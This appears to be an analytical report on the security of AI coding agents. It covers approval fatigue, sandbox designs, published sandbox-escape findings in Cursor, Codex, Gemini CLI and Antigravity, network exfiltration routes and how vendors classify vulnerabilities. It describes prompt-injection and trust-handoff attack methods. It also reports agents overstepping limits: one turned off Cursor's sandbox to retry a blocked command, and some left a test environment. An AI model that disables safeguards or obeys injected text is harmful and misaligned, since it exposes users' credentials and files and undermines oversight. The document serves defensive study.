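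People who see many similar approval requests stop paying attention to them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

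Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers' own files were also not at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic said then that the mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

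Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

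These figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The studies used different people and tasks. Yan's participants also had at most 18 requests to consider and knew that their job was to supervise the agent. Human approval may work much better when requests are rare.

Fatigue can also affect later decisions, because many platforms let a tired user click "don't ask again" and add an entry to the allowlist. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they advise platforms not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

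Users who see fewer approval prompts may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting suits work that is easy to undo, but it may come too late to stop a deletion or an upload. Users who stop reviewing altogether take a larger risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents misusing files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information.

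### Whether to keep allowlists

Lisichkin argues that vendors should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Harmful input is much harder to filter for a coding agent, which has to accept code, than for a web form, which can reject code because its users have no reason to type any. Pillar sells security products for agents, but the vendors' own fixes support its criticism of lists that rely on command names.

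Cursor says its allowlist was never a security guarantee. Its guidance calls the feature "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible. Google still sees a use for allowlists in pipelines, and its advisory, as reproduced by OSV, describes allowing a few safe commands when the input is untrusted. Anthropic keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, even in auto mode. The vendors' best argument for allowlists rests on the evidence about approval fatigue, because a list that removes routine prompts leaves people with fewer requests to read.

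Isolation also takes effort and has limits. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation. Docker used the Cursor flaw to argue for its own product, Docker Sandboxes, but according to the Japanese technology site @IT, it acknowledged that the attack would still have worked inside the sandbox. The malicious code could not have copied the user's login keys, but it could have used them while it ran, because the sandbox passes on login requests so that the agent can upload code.

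Isolation also does not prevent unwanted actions that the agent has permission to take. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. A sandboxed agent with permission to change that repository could have done the same. Pillar is right that platforms should not rely on an allowlist to protect the computer, but they still need a policy for actions that affect other systems. An allowlist is a reasonable convenience if the listed commands stay inside the sandbox, where a mistaken entry does much less damage than it did in Codex. The platform can then ask for approval only for actions with effects outside the sandbox, such as publishing a package or deleting a remote branch.

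## Sandboxes, and what counts as an escape

A sandbox protects users only if its limits are where they expect. A sandbox escape is an effect outside the sandbox that the sandbox's rules should have prevented. Pillar Security recounts, for example, that in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

Security companies use "escape" for several kinds of failure, and each needs a different fix. The operating system may have a fault, or the vendor's rules may have a gap. The sandbox may also work as designed while another program on the computer runs a file that the agent wrote.

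### Means of isolation

Every operating system has a kernel, the central program that controls files, processes, memory and network connections. Other programs request access to these through system calls. Most sandboxes make the kernel block some of those requests. Stronger ones put another kernel between the agent's programs and the host, the computer the user wants to protect.

| Means of isolation | How it works | What it shares with the host |
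| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system rules | The kernel checks a program's requests against a list of rules | The kernel, and every file and service the rules leave open |
| Container | The kernel gives the program its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, and any folders the user connects |
| Intercepting kernel, such as gVisor | A separate program answers most system calls itself | A smaller part of the kernel, and any connected folders |
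| Small virtual machine | The program runs on simulated hardware with its own kernel | The physical hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any connected folders |

On macOS, most agent platforms use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system. The vendor writes a profile, and the kernel applies it to a process when it starts. As Lisichkin explains in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (2026), a profile can only take away access the process would otherwise have. The agent is still an ordinary process on the user's computer. Apple deprecated the command for applying profiles years ago, but vendors still use it.

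Vendors build sandboxes on Linux by combining several separate features. Namespaces give a process its own view of the file system, the process list or the network, so a program may have no network connection. Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make, and Landlock limits which files it can use. In November 2025, Codex used Landlock and seccomp, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). It has since moved to seccomp and bubblewrap, a small tool that builds sandboxes out of namespaces.

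Containers rely on many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap, so a serious flaw in the Linux kernel could defeat either. gVisor reduces this risk because the agent's programs make few direct requests to the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agent-generated code in isolated environments such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users or workloads that must not share data.

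The table's order is only a rough guide to strength because configuration can reverse it. A virtual machine with access to the user's whole home folder protects the files there less well than a strict Seatbelt profile does. Sandboxes can also interfere with each other. Claude Code's Linux sandbox may fail to start inside a container, and Anthropic warns that the setting that lets it run there weakens security considerably.

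### What the platforms do by default

The table shows what happens on the user's own computer with default settings. The Claude Code entry comes from Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, and the Codex entry comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documentation as of June. The Cursor entry is based on Lisichkin's *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026), and the OpenClaw entry on the study by Zhang and colleagues.

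| Platform | Sandbox | Files that shell commands can change | Network access for shell commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Off | Any that the user can change | Unrestricted |
| Codex | On | The project and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | On for commands that run automatically | The project and temporary folders | Off |
| OpenClaw | None in the runtime | Any that the user can change | Unrestricted |

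Permission checks still apply when the sandbox is off, but if they allow a dangerous command, nothing at the operating-system level limits the damage.

Users can turn on Claude Code's sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files, local tool servers, or hooks. The sandbox does not run directly on Windows, whereas Codex has a Windows sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, but users can set it to exit instead.

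Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Depending on the permission mode, the user or the classifier reviews the retry. But if an allowlist entry matches the command, Claude Code runs it outside the sandbox without asking. A user might have added that entry assuming the sandbox would contain the command. Strict sandbox mode turns off these retries.

To cover everything in a session, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. Codex's cloud version already runs in containers that OpenAI manages, away from the user's computer.

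### Four boundaries

A sandbox may limit files, processes, network connections and credentials, and these limits can fail independently.

Sandboxes need separate rules for reading and writing files. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can write only to a few folders but can read almost any file on the computer, including those that contain credentials. Lisichkin found that the Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI sandboxes also let commands read files outside the project.

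Two parts of the same platform may also enforce different rules. Cursor users can list files that the agent should ignore. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *How does .cursorignore interact with Auto-Run in Sandbox inside a Dev Container*, the agent's file tools always check this list, but the sandbox applies it to shell commands only in projects that use Git. So in projects without Git, a shell command may be able to read a file that the agent's file tools would not open.

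**Processes.** A sandbox should cover any program that a sandboxed command starts, and it should stop the command from getting an outside program to act for it. On macOS, applications can control one another with messages called Apple Events, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks by default. If a user allows them, a sandboxed command can launch applications outside the sandbox without a prompt, even though the command's own file limits still apply.

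Anthropic lets users turn off the file limits in Claude Code's sandbox and keep the network limits, but warns that a command could then edit the user's startup files or Claude Code's own settings to give itself more access later. Keeping only the file limits is also unsafe, because a command can send any login keys it can read over the network. Anthropic concludes that a sandbox needs both kinds of limit.

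The network boundary can also depend on the permission mode. With the sandbox on, Claude Code normally asks the user or the classifier before a command contacts a new host. In the mode that skips permission checks, it allows the connection unless a stricter network setting or a denylist entry blocks the host. Users who turn off the prompts and rely on the sandbox for protection may not realise that this also lets commands contact new hosts without approval.

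The safest arrangement is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. Codex's cloud version makes stored secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. If the agent needs to log in to a service, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to the agent's requests, as in Docker Sandboxes. Claude Code offers this as an option, and Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes the same approach.

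The proxy then has to send credentials only to destinations the user has approved. With the Docker flaw CVE-2026-136998, it could send a credential elsewhere, even while the agent stayed inside its virtual machine.

### Three kinds of escape

**An isolation break** defeats the mechanism that enforces the sandbox's rules. CVE-2023-32364, for example, was a logic flaw in macOS that let a sandboxed process escape its restrictions. A platform vendor with a sensible sandbox profile could still have been exposed. Apple had to fix the flaw, and did so in July 2023.

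**An uncovered path** is a way out of the sandbox that the vendor's rules don't block. The operating system enforces those rules correctly, so the vendor has to change them.

A **trust handoff** occurs when a program outside the sandbox runs or relies on something the agent wrote inside it. This can happen even when the agent follows every rule. For example, the agent might write a project settings file that causes a Git extension outside the sandbox to run a program. The vendor can stop the agent from writing the file or stop the extension from relying on it.

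The distinction matters when a vendor announces a fix, because a stronger kernel boundary would help against isolation breaks but would not by itself stop an editor on the host from running a file in a shared project folder.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

On 20 July 2026, Pillar Security published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a set of seven findings affecting Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. Pillar sells a product that monitors trust handoffs on developers' computers, so it has an interest in presenting these handoffs as a serious problem. But Cursor published advisories for several of the findings, and Techzine reports that vendors have confirmed and fixed most of the seven.

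Cohen and colleagues group the findings into four failure modes: denylists with gaps, project settings that work as code, allowlists that approve commands by name, and privileged services outside the sandbox. These categories describe the design mistakes, while the last column below classifies each finding by the kind of escape.

| Finding | Product | What failed | Kind of escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
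| Seatbelt profile | Antigravity | The profile allowed whatever it did not forbid | Uncovered path |
| Docker service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to a privileged service | Uncovered path |
| Python environment | Cursor | An extension ran a Python program the agent had changed | Trust handoff |
| Renamed Git folder | Cursor | The rules protected one file name, and an extension trusted another | Uncovered path and trust handoff |
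| GitPwned | Codex | A command on the allowlist ran outside the sandbox | Uncovered path |
| Hook settings | Cursor | Cursor ran a command from a file the agent had written | Trust handoff |
| Editor task | Antigravity | The editor ran a task the agent had written | Trust handoff |

None of the seven cases clearly breaks isolation, and four involve a trust handoff. Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. That description is broad enough to include GitPwned, where the problem was that Codex had wrongly exempted a command from the sandbox.

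#### The Seatbelt profile

The Antigravity finding is the closest to an isolation break. Google's Seatbelt profile allowed everything by default and listed prohibitions, rather than denying everything and listing exceptions. macOS normally marks files that a sandboxed process creates and refuses to launch marked applications outside the sandbox. Lisichkin found that the profile let the agent create an application in a form that could not carry the mark.

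His method built on CVE-2023-32364. He reports that Apple's fix did not protect Antigravity because the profile still allowed the operations involved. A stricter profile would have blocked the attack, though one could also assign some of the fault to Apple's check.

The attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and had let all commands run without approval while the terminal sandbox was on. These conditions make the flaw less likely to affect a typical user. But Lisichkin points out that people often turn on a sandbox because they want to stop reviewing commands, and those users were the ones at risk.

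Denying access by default takes more work, because the vendor has to find every service the agent legitimately needs, and a missing permission can make ordinary commands hang without explanation. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all denied access by default, so Lisichkin looked for another way out of their sandboxes.

#### The Docker service

Docker Desktop runs containers on a Mac through a background service with wide access to the user's files. The three sandboxes stopped an agent from changing files outside the project, but they let it contact this service when network access was on. Lisichkin showed that an agent could then use the service to read and change the user's home folder.

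The attack worked only if Docker Desktop was running and the user had turned on network access, which is off by default in Codex and Cursor. Lisichkin says almost every Mac that runs one of these agents has Docker Desktop, but he gives no data for this.

Cursor rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI paid Lisichkin for the report but classified it as informational and did not request a CVE. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's overview lists the finding as fixed, which is misleading because Lisichkin's account describes a fix only for Cursor.

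OpenAI said that a network proxy blocks access to services such as Docker unless the user explicitly allows it. According to the June version of its documentation, however, this proxy is off by default. A user who turned on network access without turning on the proxy would have had unrestricted outgoing connections.

Pillar's series does not cover Claude Code, but that is not evidence that Claude Code avoids this problem. Anthropic warns in its documentation that access to Docker's service effectively gives access to the host. Docker commands do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests exempting the ones a user needs. Those commands then run with the user's full access.

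#### Files that other programs run

Cohen's *The hook was already in the workspace* (2026) describes the simplest trust handoff. Cursor could read hook settings written for Claude Code, and the sandbox allowed the agent to write a hook into a project settings file. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the hook's command outside the sandbox without asking the user.

According to NIST's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the flaw affected Cursor before version 3.0.0, and the file could also come from a malicious project. The flaw's severity score is 8.5 out of 10. Cohen thinks it arose partly because vendors carefully protect their own settings but overlook those they support for compatibility with other products. He recommends that Cursor ask for approval, showing the command and its source file, and preferably run hooks under the same sandbox rules as other commands.

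The Python finding involved a virtual environment, a folder that gives a project its own Python interpreter and libraries. Cursor's Python extension looked for interpreters and ran the one it found in the project. If an agent replaced that interpreter, the extension would run the agent's program outside the sandbox. Cursor has fixed the flaw.

*Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) describes a way around Cursor's sandbox. The sandbox blocked changes to Git's usual settings file, but Git can also keep its settings in a folder with another name, and an agent could create a repository that used such a folder. Cursor's Git extension automatically detected the new repository and ran Git on it with the agent's settings. The attack would have failed if the sandbox's rule had covered the folder the repository actually used, or if the extension had ignored settings from new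 repositories. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

Codex has a rule of the first type for a project's main repository. If the repository keeps its settings elsewhere, Codex makes that location read-only too. This is more reliable than matching a file name because it follows the way Git finds its settings.

Google built Antigravity on VS Code, which can run tasks when a user opens a project. Antigravity already blocked the agent from changing several files in the editor's settings folder, but not the one that defines these tasks. Lisichkin explains in *A time bomb in .vscode* (2026) that a malicious task did nothing until the user reopened the project, then ran outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Google accepted this report and the Seatbelt one as valid but lowered their severity.

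Lisichkin argues that no list of forbidden or permitted files can solve this problem, and that the editor should refuse to run settings the agent wrote. He is right that a vendor can always forget a file, but lists can still help a lot. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own hook settings, the project's Git hooks and the whole VS Code settings folder, and users cannot exempt individual files. These rules would have stopped a sandboxed shell command from writing the files used in the hook and task attacks.

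Lists are less useful for files that an agent needs to change. Anthropic's list omits Python environments, and blocking writes to them would stop an agent from installing libraries there. In that case it is safer to change the program that reads the files, for example by having an extension prompt the user before running an interpreter it has not encountered before.

### The network boundary

Platforms often limit network access with an allowlist of domains. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands reach the internet only through a proxy, which checks the name of the requested host. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name an approved host and reach a different site behind the same provider, a technique known as domain fronting. Vercel, whose Sandbox service runs untrusted code on remote machines, similarly warns that its domain rules do not control which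 site on a shared server receives the request.

Attackers can also use an approved site to receive stolen data. Anthropic warns against allowing broad domains such as github.com for this reason. In the Comment and Control attacks, researchers collected secrets from GitHub comments.

#### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a website, it normally looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup may pass through several servers and can reach one controlled by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data hidden in the requested name, even if the program never connects to the attacker's website.

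The sandbox mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, restricted ordinary connections but left DNS lookups open, so code inside it could still send information out. The agent did not need to break the isolation or get another program to run its files, because the sandbox did not cover this path. A user who tested the sandbox only by trying to open a website would have missed the gap.

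Vercel's strictest setting blocks all outgoing traffic, including DNS, and its domain allowlists also apply to DNS lookups. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, commands run without a connection to the user's network and cannot send DNS traffic out directly.

Lookups can also lead a program to the wrong place, because the owner of an approved domain could point its name to a service on the user's own computer. Claude Code's proxy has refused most such connections since version 2.1.284. Codex's optional proxy also checks for private addresses, but OpenAI says that an address could change between the check and the connection, so the check only reduces the risk.

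#### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a way to get data out of Vercel Sandbox despite a domain allowlist. According to Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026), the method used digital certificates, which computers exchange to prove their identity. A program in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server. While processing the certificate, that server could contact a server the attacker controlled and pass on information from the sandbox.

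The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so its network rules appeared to work. Vercel cannot easily fix the problem by adding the attacker's address to a denylist, because its firewall detects only a connection to an approved destination. The case resembles a trust handoff, except that the trusting program was on a remote server instead of the user's computer.

AIR is the only source for the claim. AIR told Smalley that Vercel needed time to find a fix and did not yet know how the fix would work. Vercel had not responded to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but could not rule it out.

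The flaw matters only to customers who had restricted the sandbox's network access. Vercel Sandbox can reach the whole internet by default, so an agent with default settings could send data to an attacker without the flaw. Customers who need the allowlist can reduce the damage by keeping credentials outside the sandbox, though a program inside could still leak the project's source code or other private data.

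### Whether a sandbox around the agent protects the host

Vendors and users often assume that confining the agent protects the rest of the computer. The argument has three premises:

1. The operating system enforces the sandbox's rules.
2. The rules stop the agent from affecting anything outside the project directly.
3. Changes inside the project cannot cause harmful actions outside it.

In an isolation break, the sandbox fails to enforce its rules. With an uncovered path, the rules don't stop something they were claimed to stop. Both can be fixed without abandoning the basic design. Trust handoffs are a more general problem because they contradict the assumption that a project is self-contained. Developers' tools routinely read project files to decide what to run, and did so before agents existed.

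The sandbox is still useful, because an agent that can change only the project has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can change every file the user owns. The hook and task attacks also required the editor to act, and the vendor could remove that step.

Lisichkin argues that a sandbox that shares the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents, because an attacker can escape it with enough effort. He recommends tools such as gVisor, stronger containers and human review for long-term protection. But Pillar's seven findings are weak evidence against shared kernels, since none depended on breaking the kernel. Moving the agent to a virtual machine would not have stopped the hook attack if Cursor still read the same project folder from the host.

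Isolating the project as well as the agent is a better response to the trust-handoff problem. A platform could copy the project into a virtual machine, let the agent work there, and delete the machine afterwards. The user would receive the result as a patch, which lists the changed lines, instead of sharing a live folder with the agent.

The host's editor would then have no access to the agent's files during the session, so the Python, Git, hook and task attacks could not reach the host at that stage. The agent could not contact Docker on the host either, provided the virtual machine had no connection to it. Codex's cloud version has several of these properties, although it uses containers. It gives the agent no internet access unless the user enables it.

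Running an agent in a virtual machine takes more work than using a local sandbox. The project's dependencies must be installed in the virtual machine, and the developer may not see changes as they happen. Some tasks also need credentials or network access, and a virtual machine does not stop an agent from misusing them.

Applying the patch can also become a trust handoff, because a reviewer may overlook a new settings file among hundreds of changed lines, and malicious source code could still run when the user builds the program. To make review easier, a platform can list changes to hooks, editor tasks and build scripts separately and leave them out unless the user accepts them. For local agents, Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file, so that other programs can treat the agent's files more cautiously.

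## When a reported weakness counts as a vulnerability

Pillar found a flaw involving hooks in Cursor and another involving tasks in Antigravity. Both were trust handoffs, in which the editor ran a command from a settings file the agent had written. The Cursor flaw received a CVE, but Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity one. Vendors judge similar reports differently partly because they disagree about what they promised their products would prevent, and about how much risk a user accepts by clicking "trust".

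### The CVE programme's definition

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE identifiers, and many of them are vendors that do so for their own products. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading data, changing something or stopping a system from working. The definition adds that the weakness allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

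A vendor makes a policy explicit when it declares a security boundary, which is a separation it promises to enforce and to fix if it fails. OpenAI says that Codex's sandbox keeps commands from changing files outside the project by default, so a command that changes one violates an explicit policy. Implicit policies are harder to identify. Browser vendors, for example, don't need to write down that a web page must not read a user's login keys, because people already expect this.

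Vendors can also say that a feature is not a security boundary, as Cursor does when it calls its command allowlist "best-effort". This lowers what users can expect, but a flaw in the feature can still count as a vulnerability. The flaw that let attackers bypass Cursor's allowlist through environment variables received a CVE.

Under the CVE rules, getting past a detection method that is imperfect by nature should not normally count as a vulnerability. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is expected to misjudge some dangerous commands, but a programming mistake that let commands skip the classifier could qualify. Deliberately malicious code does not count, so a skill written to steal passwords gets no CVE, but a legitimate product that someone has made malicious may get one, as the Amazon Q extension did. A CVE Numbering Authority may not base its decision solely on a product's use of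 AI, and if it still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier.

Some CNAs publish a different definition. The one quoted by the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVEs for Erlang-related software, does not mention a security policy. Under that definition, an assessor only has to decide whether exploiting the weakness causes harm. Under the current definition, the assessor must also decide what the product was supposed to prevent, which is what vendors and researchers mostly argue about.

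### Four verdicts

A vendor that investigates a report and can reproduce the behaviour has roughly four verdicts to choose from:

| Verdict | What it means | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | The product allows something that its stated or implied rules forbid | The vendor repairs it, and users update |
| Accepted risk | The behaviour can cause harm, but the vendor has chosen to leave it | Users decide whether to live with it |
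| User misconfiguration | The user turned off a protection or exposed the product against clear advice | The user changes the setting |
| Model behaviour that no patch removes | The model sometimes follows malicious text | The vendor makes this rarer and limits what the model can do |

Under the CVE rules, an insecure default should count as a vulnerability, especially if it would surprise users or lets an attacker exploit the product directly. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may make an exception for a default that is well documented and widely known. A weakness should not count if it results from an authorised user making a well-documented change to a default.

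That last rule excuses the vendor only for the protection the user gave up by changing a setting. In Pillar's Seatbelt finding in Antigravity, the users exposed to the attack had chosen to give up Secure Mode's protection, but they had also turned on the terminal sandbox, and the sandbox failed.

Vendors classify some reports as model behaviour rather than vulnerabilities because they do not expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI has concluded that complete prevention is not currently feasible for browsers that contain agents, according to *OpenAI: It may not be possible to fully provide security in artificial intelligence-based browsers*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency response team. A report that shows only that a model followed instructions on a malicious web page therefore describes a known limitation.

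Most reports also show what the model could do once it obeys. One way to separate the two issues is to assume that the model does whatever the attacker wants. If the product then lets the model cross a promised limit, the product has a vulnerability, however rarely a real model would comply. OpenAI's treatment of GitPwned is consistent with this test. Cohen and colleagues report that OpenAI eventually paid a bounty for a high-severity bug, even though the model had refused in the first review.

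### Difficulty and severity

Google classified both Antigravity findings as "Other valid security vulnerabilities". It lowered their severity because an attack would work only if the user was deceived or trusted a repository containing injected instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the technology site Neowin, reports that Google did not patch either flaw. If so, Google treated them as accepted risks even though it had classified them as vulnerabilities.

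Pillar replied that trusting a repository that turns out to be malicious is the everyday risk of using a coding agent. This reply is a fair answer to the claim that the attack is unlikely, though it does not show how often such repositories reach developers.

The CVE definition doesn't require an attack to be easy. Difficulty affects the severity score, and a vendor can reasonably fix the easiest attacks first. Google's reason fits the Seatbelt finding better than the task finding, because the Seatbelt attack needed an unusual combination of settings. Pillar presents the task attack as a bypass of Secure Mode, which is on by default. Apart from the injected instruction, that attack only needed the user to reopen the project.

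### Working as designed

A vendor may also argue that nothing failed, as it could with the Codex weakness that Novee found in build pipelines. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, the weakness affected a workflow that looks for duplicate issues, in which an attacker could use a file to influence a second agent.

On a narrow view, the sandbox worked as designed. It is supposed to let the agent change project files, and AGENTS.md, which holds Codex's standing instructions, is a project file. OpenAI tightened its own workflows and warned other maintainers, which fits that view. But the sandbox limited only where the agent could write, and the workflow also needed to ensure that text from one run could not control another.

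If this is treated as a configuration problem, each project has to fix it separately. Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it attacked in the three vendors' agents.

The line between flaw and design is even less clear for Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude Desktop application. In *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026), Weizman reports that any browser extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the problem remains because other features, such as Claude Code Remote Control, also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

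Features that let users control an agent from a browser are designed to let the browser send it commands, and an extension that controls the page can send them too. But someone who lets an extension alter web pages on a home computer probably does not expect it to run programs on a work laptop. "Accepted risk" would be a defensible verdict if the vendor explained this exposure clearly and let employers turn the feature off. Without such a warning, the user's expectation starts to look like an implicit security policy.

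### Workspace trust and the embedded browsers

Many code editors ask whether the user trusts a project folder before enabling everything the project can do. Microsoft calls this Workspace Trust in VS Code, and several agent platforms have a similar prompt. Vendors have cited such prompts as a reason to reject vulnerability reports.

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security, where Weizman works, published flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Agents use these browsers to preview web pages they are building or to read documentation. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* explains that the researchers tested three rules that ordinary browsers enforce. A page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write the address bar.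 Each of the five products broke one of them:

| Product | What went wrong | Status on 29 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | A page could hide a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read files outside its project | Not among those Forever listed as open |
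| VS Code | A local page could read files outside its project | Not fixed |
| Codex | A local page could read files outside its project | Not fixed |

The Cursor flaw involved both the model's behaviour and a fault in the product. The model had to act on the hidden command, which it did not always do, and the user had to approve the command with a keypress. When Cursor's sandbox then blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. Better training might make the model less likely to do this, but the vendor is responsible for a sandbox that the agent can turn off.

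The dispute over trust is about the flaws that exposed local files. An attack worked only if the user opened a malicious project, asked the agent to set it up and clicked a link to a page in the project. Claude Desktop and VS Code tried to restrict such a page to its project folder, but the restriction did not cover background scripts that the page started. Codex had no such restriction. On Forever's test machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out.

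Anthropic and Microsoft both declined the reports, citing Workspace Trust. OpenAI had not answered a report Forever sent on 27 July. Weizman replied that refusing to trust a project makes an agent unusable, so everyone accepts the trust prompt. He said that in practice "that prompt provides zero protection to the user." Forever has an interest in this conclusion. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that its report is partly advertising, although the technical details are well documented.

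Anthropic's decisions appear inconsistent. It declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that another security company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Noma may have demonstrated the problem differently, or a different reviewer may have handled its report. But if both reports described the same flaw, the user's trust in the folder cannot have been a decisive reason to reject Forever's report.

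### The argument from consent

Anthropic used similar reasoning about GhostApproval, a weakness that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. A malicious project could contain a symbolic link that made an edit appear to be inside the project when it actually changed a file elsewhere. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the problem high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

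The full argument has five premises:

1. The user agreed before the harmful action took place.
2. The user understood what the agreement allowed.
3. The user could have refused and still used the product.
4. The agreement covered what later happened, including any changes to the project.
5. An action that the user agreed to in this way does not cross a security boundary.

The last premise is reasonable. Developer tools exist to run a project's code, so if running malicious code from a project the user had trusted counted as a vulnerability, every build tool would have one that nobody could fix. The disputes are about whether the other premises hold.

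Some products have acted before asking for consent. Hayes's *The Workspace Trap* describes findings by three research teams that the coding assistants Amazon Q, Claude Code and Windsurf ran settings from a project before showing any consent prompt. In the GhostApproval tests, Windsurf changed the file before displaying its "accept" and "reject" buttons. The user could only undo the change, so there was no prior consent to rely on.

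Whether the user understood the request depends on what the product displayed. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified a link to Claude's own settings file, but the prompt mentioned only an edit to a file called project settings.json. Even a user who read the whole prompt would not have learned from it that the edit would change Claude's settings. Claude Code has resolved such links since at least version 2.1.173, which weakens Anthropic's position that the earlier prompt was adequate.

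A folder-trust prompt is broader. The best defence of the decisions by Anthropic and Microsoft is that this breadth is intended. A project that can run its own setup script could already read the user's files, so a page that reads them gives the attacker nothing new. But agent platforms restrict what a trusted project can run. Setup commands may need approval or run in a sandbox, and Codex denies them network access by default. A page that can read files and send them out may therefore do something that the project's commands could not.

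Claude Desktop and VS Code also tried to restrict local pages to the project folder. The vendors would have had no reason to do this if trusting a folder meant giving its pages access to the whole disk. The restriction is therefore good evidence of an implicit security policy, which the flaw violated. The case against Codex is less direct because OpenAI had built no such restriction, so the argument depends on what users expect of browsers in general.

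Weizman gives no figures for his claim that everyone accepts the prompt, but the claim is consistent with the high approval rates for permission requests. Users can refuse the prompt and inspect an unfamiliar project in a plain text editor first, but refusing means giving up the agent for that project. A user who only wants the agent to explain unfamiliar code has no obvious middle option.

Consent can also become outdated, because a folder's contents can change after the user has trusted it, through an update from the project's authors or an edit by the agent. Platforms have not always checked for this. In the Codex and Docker flaws described in earlier sections, an approval remained in effect after the thing approved had changed.

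The argument that the user consented holds when a prompt accurately describes a specific action and the platform then performs that action. It is much weaker when the user has only trusted a folder and a separate platform rule should have blocked the action. By that standard, the file-reading flaws in Claude Desktop and VS Code were vulnerabilities, and so was GhostApproval in Claude Code.

### Whether existing weakness classes fit

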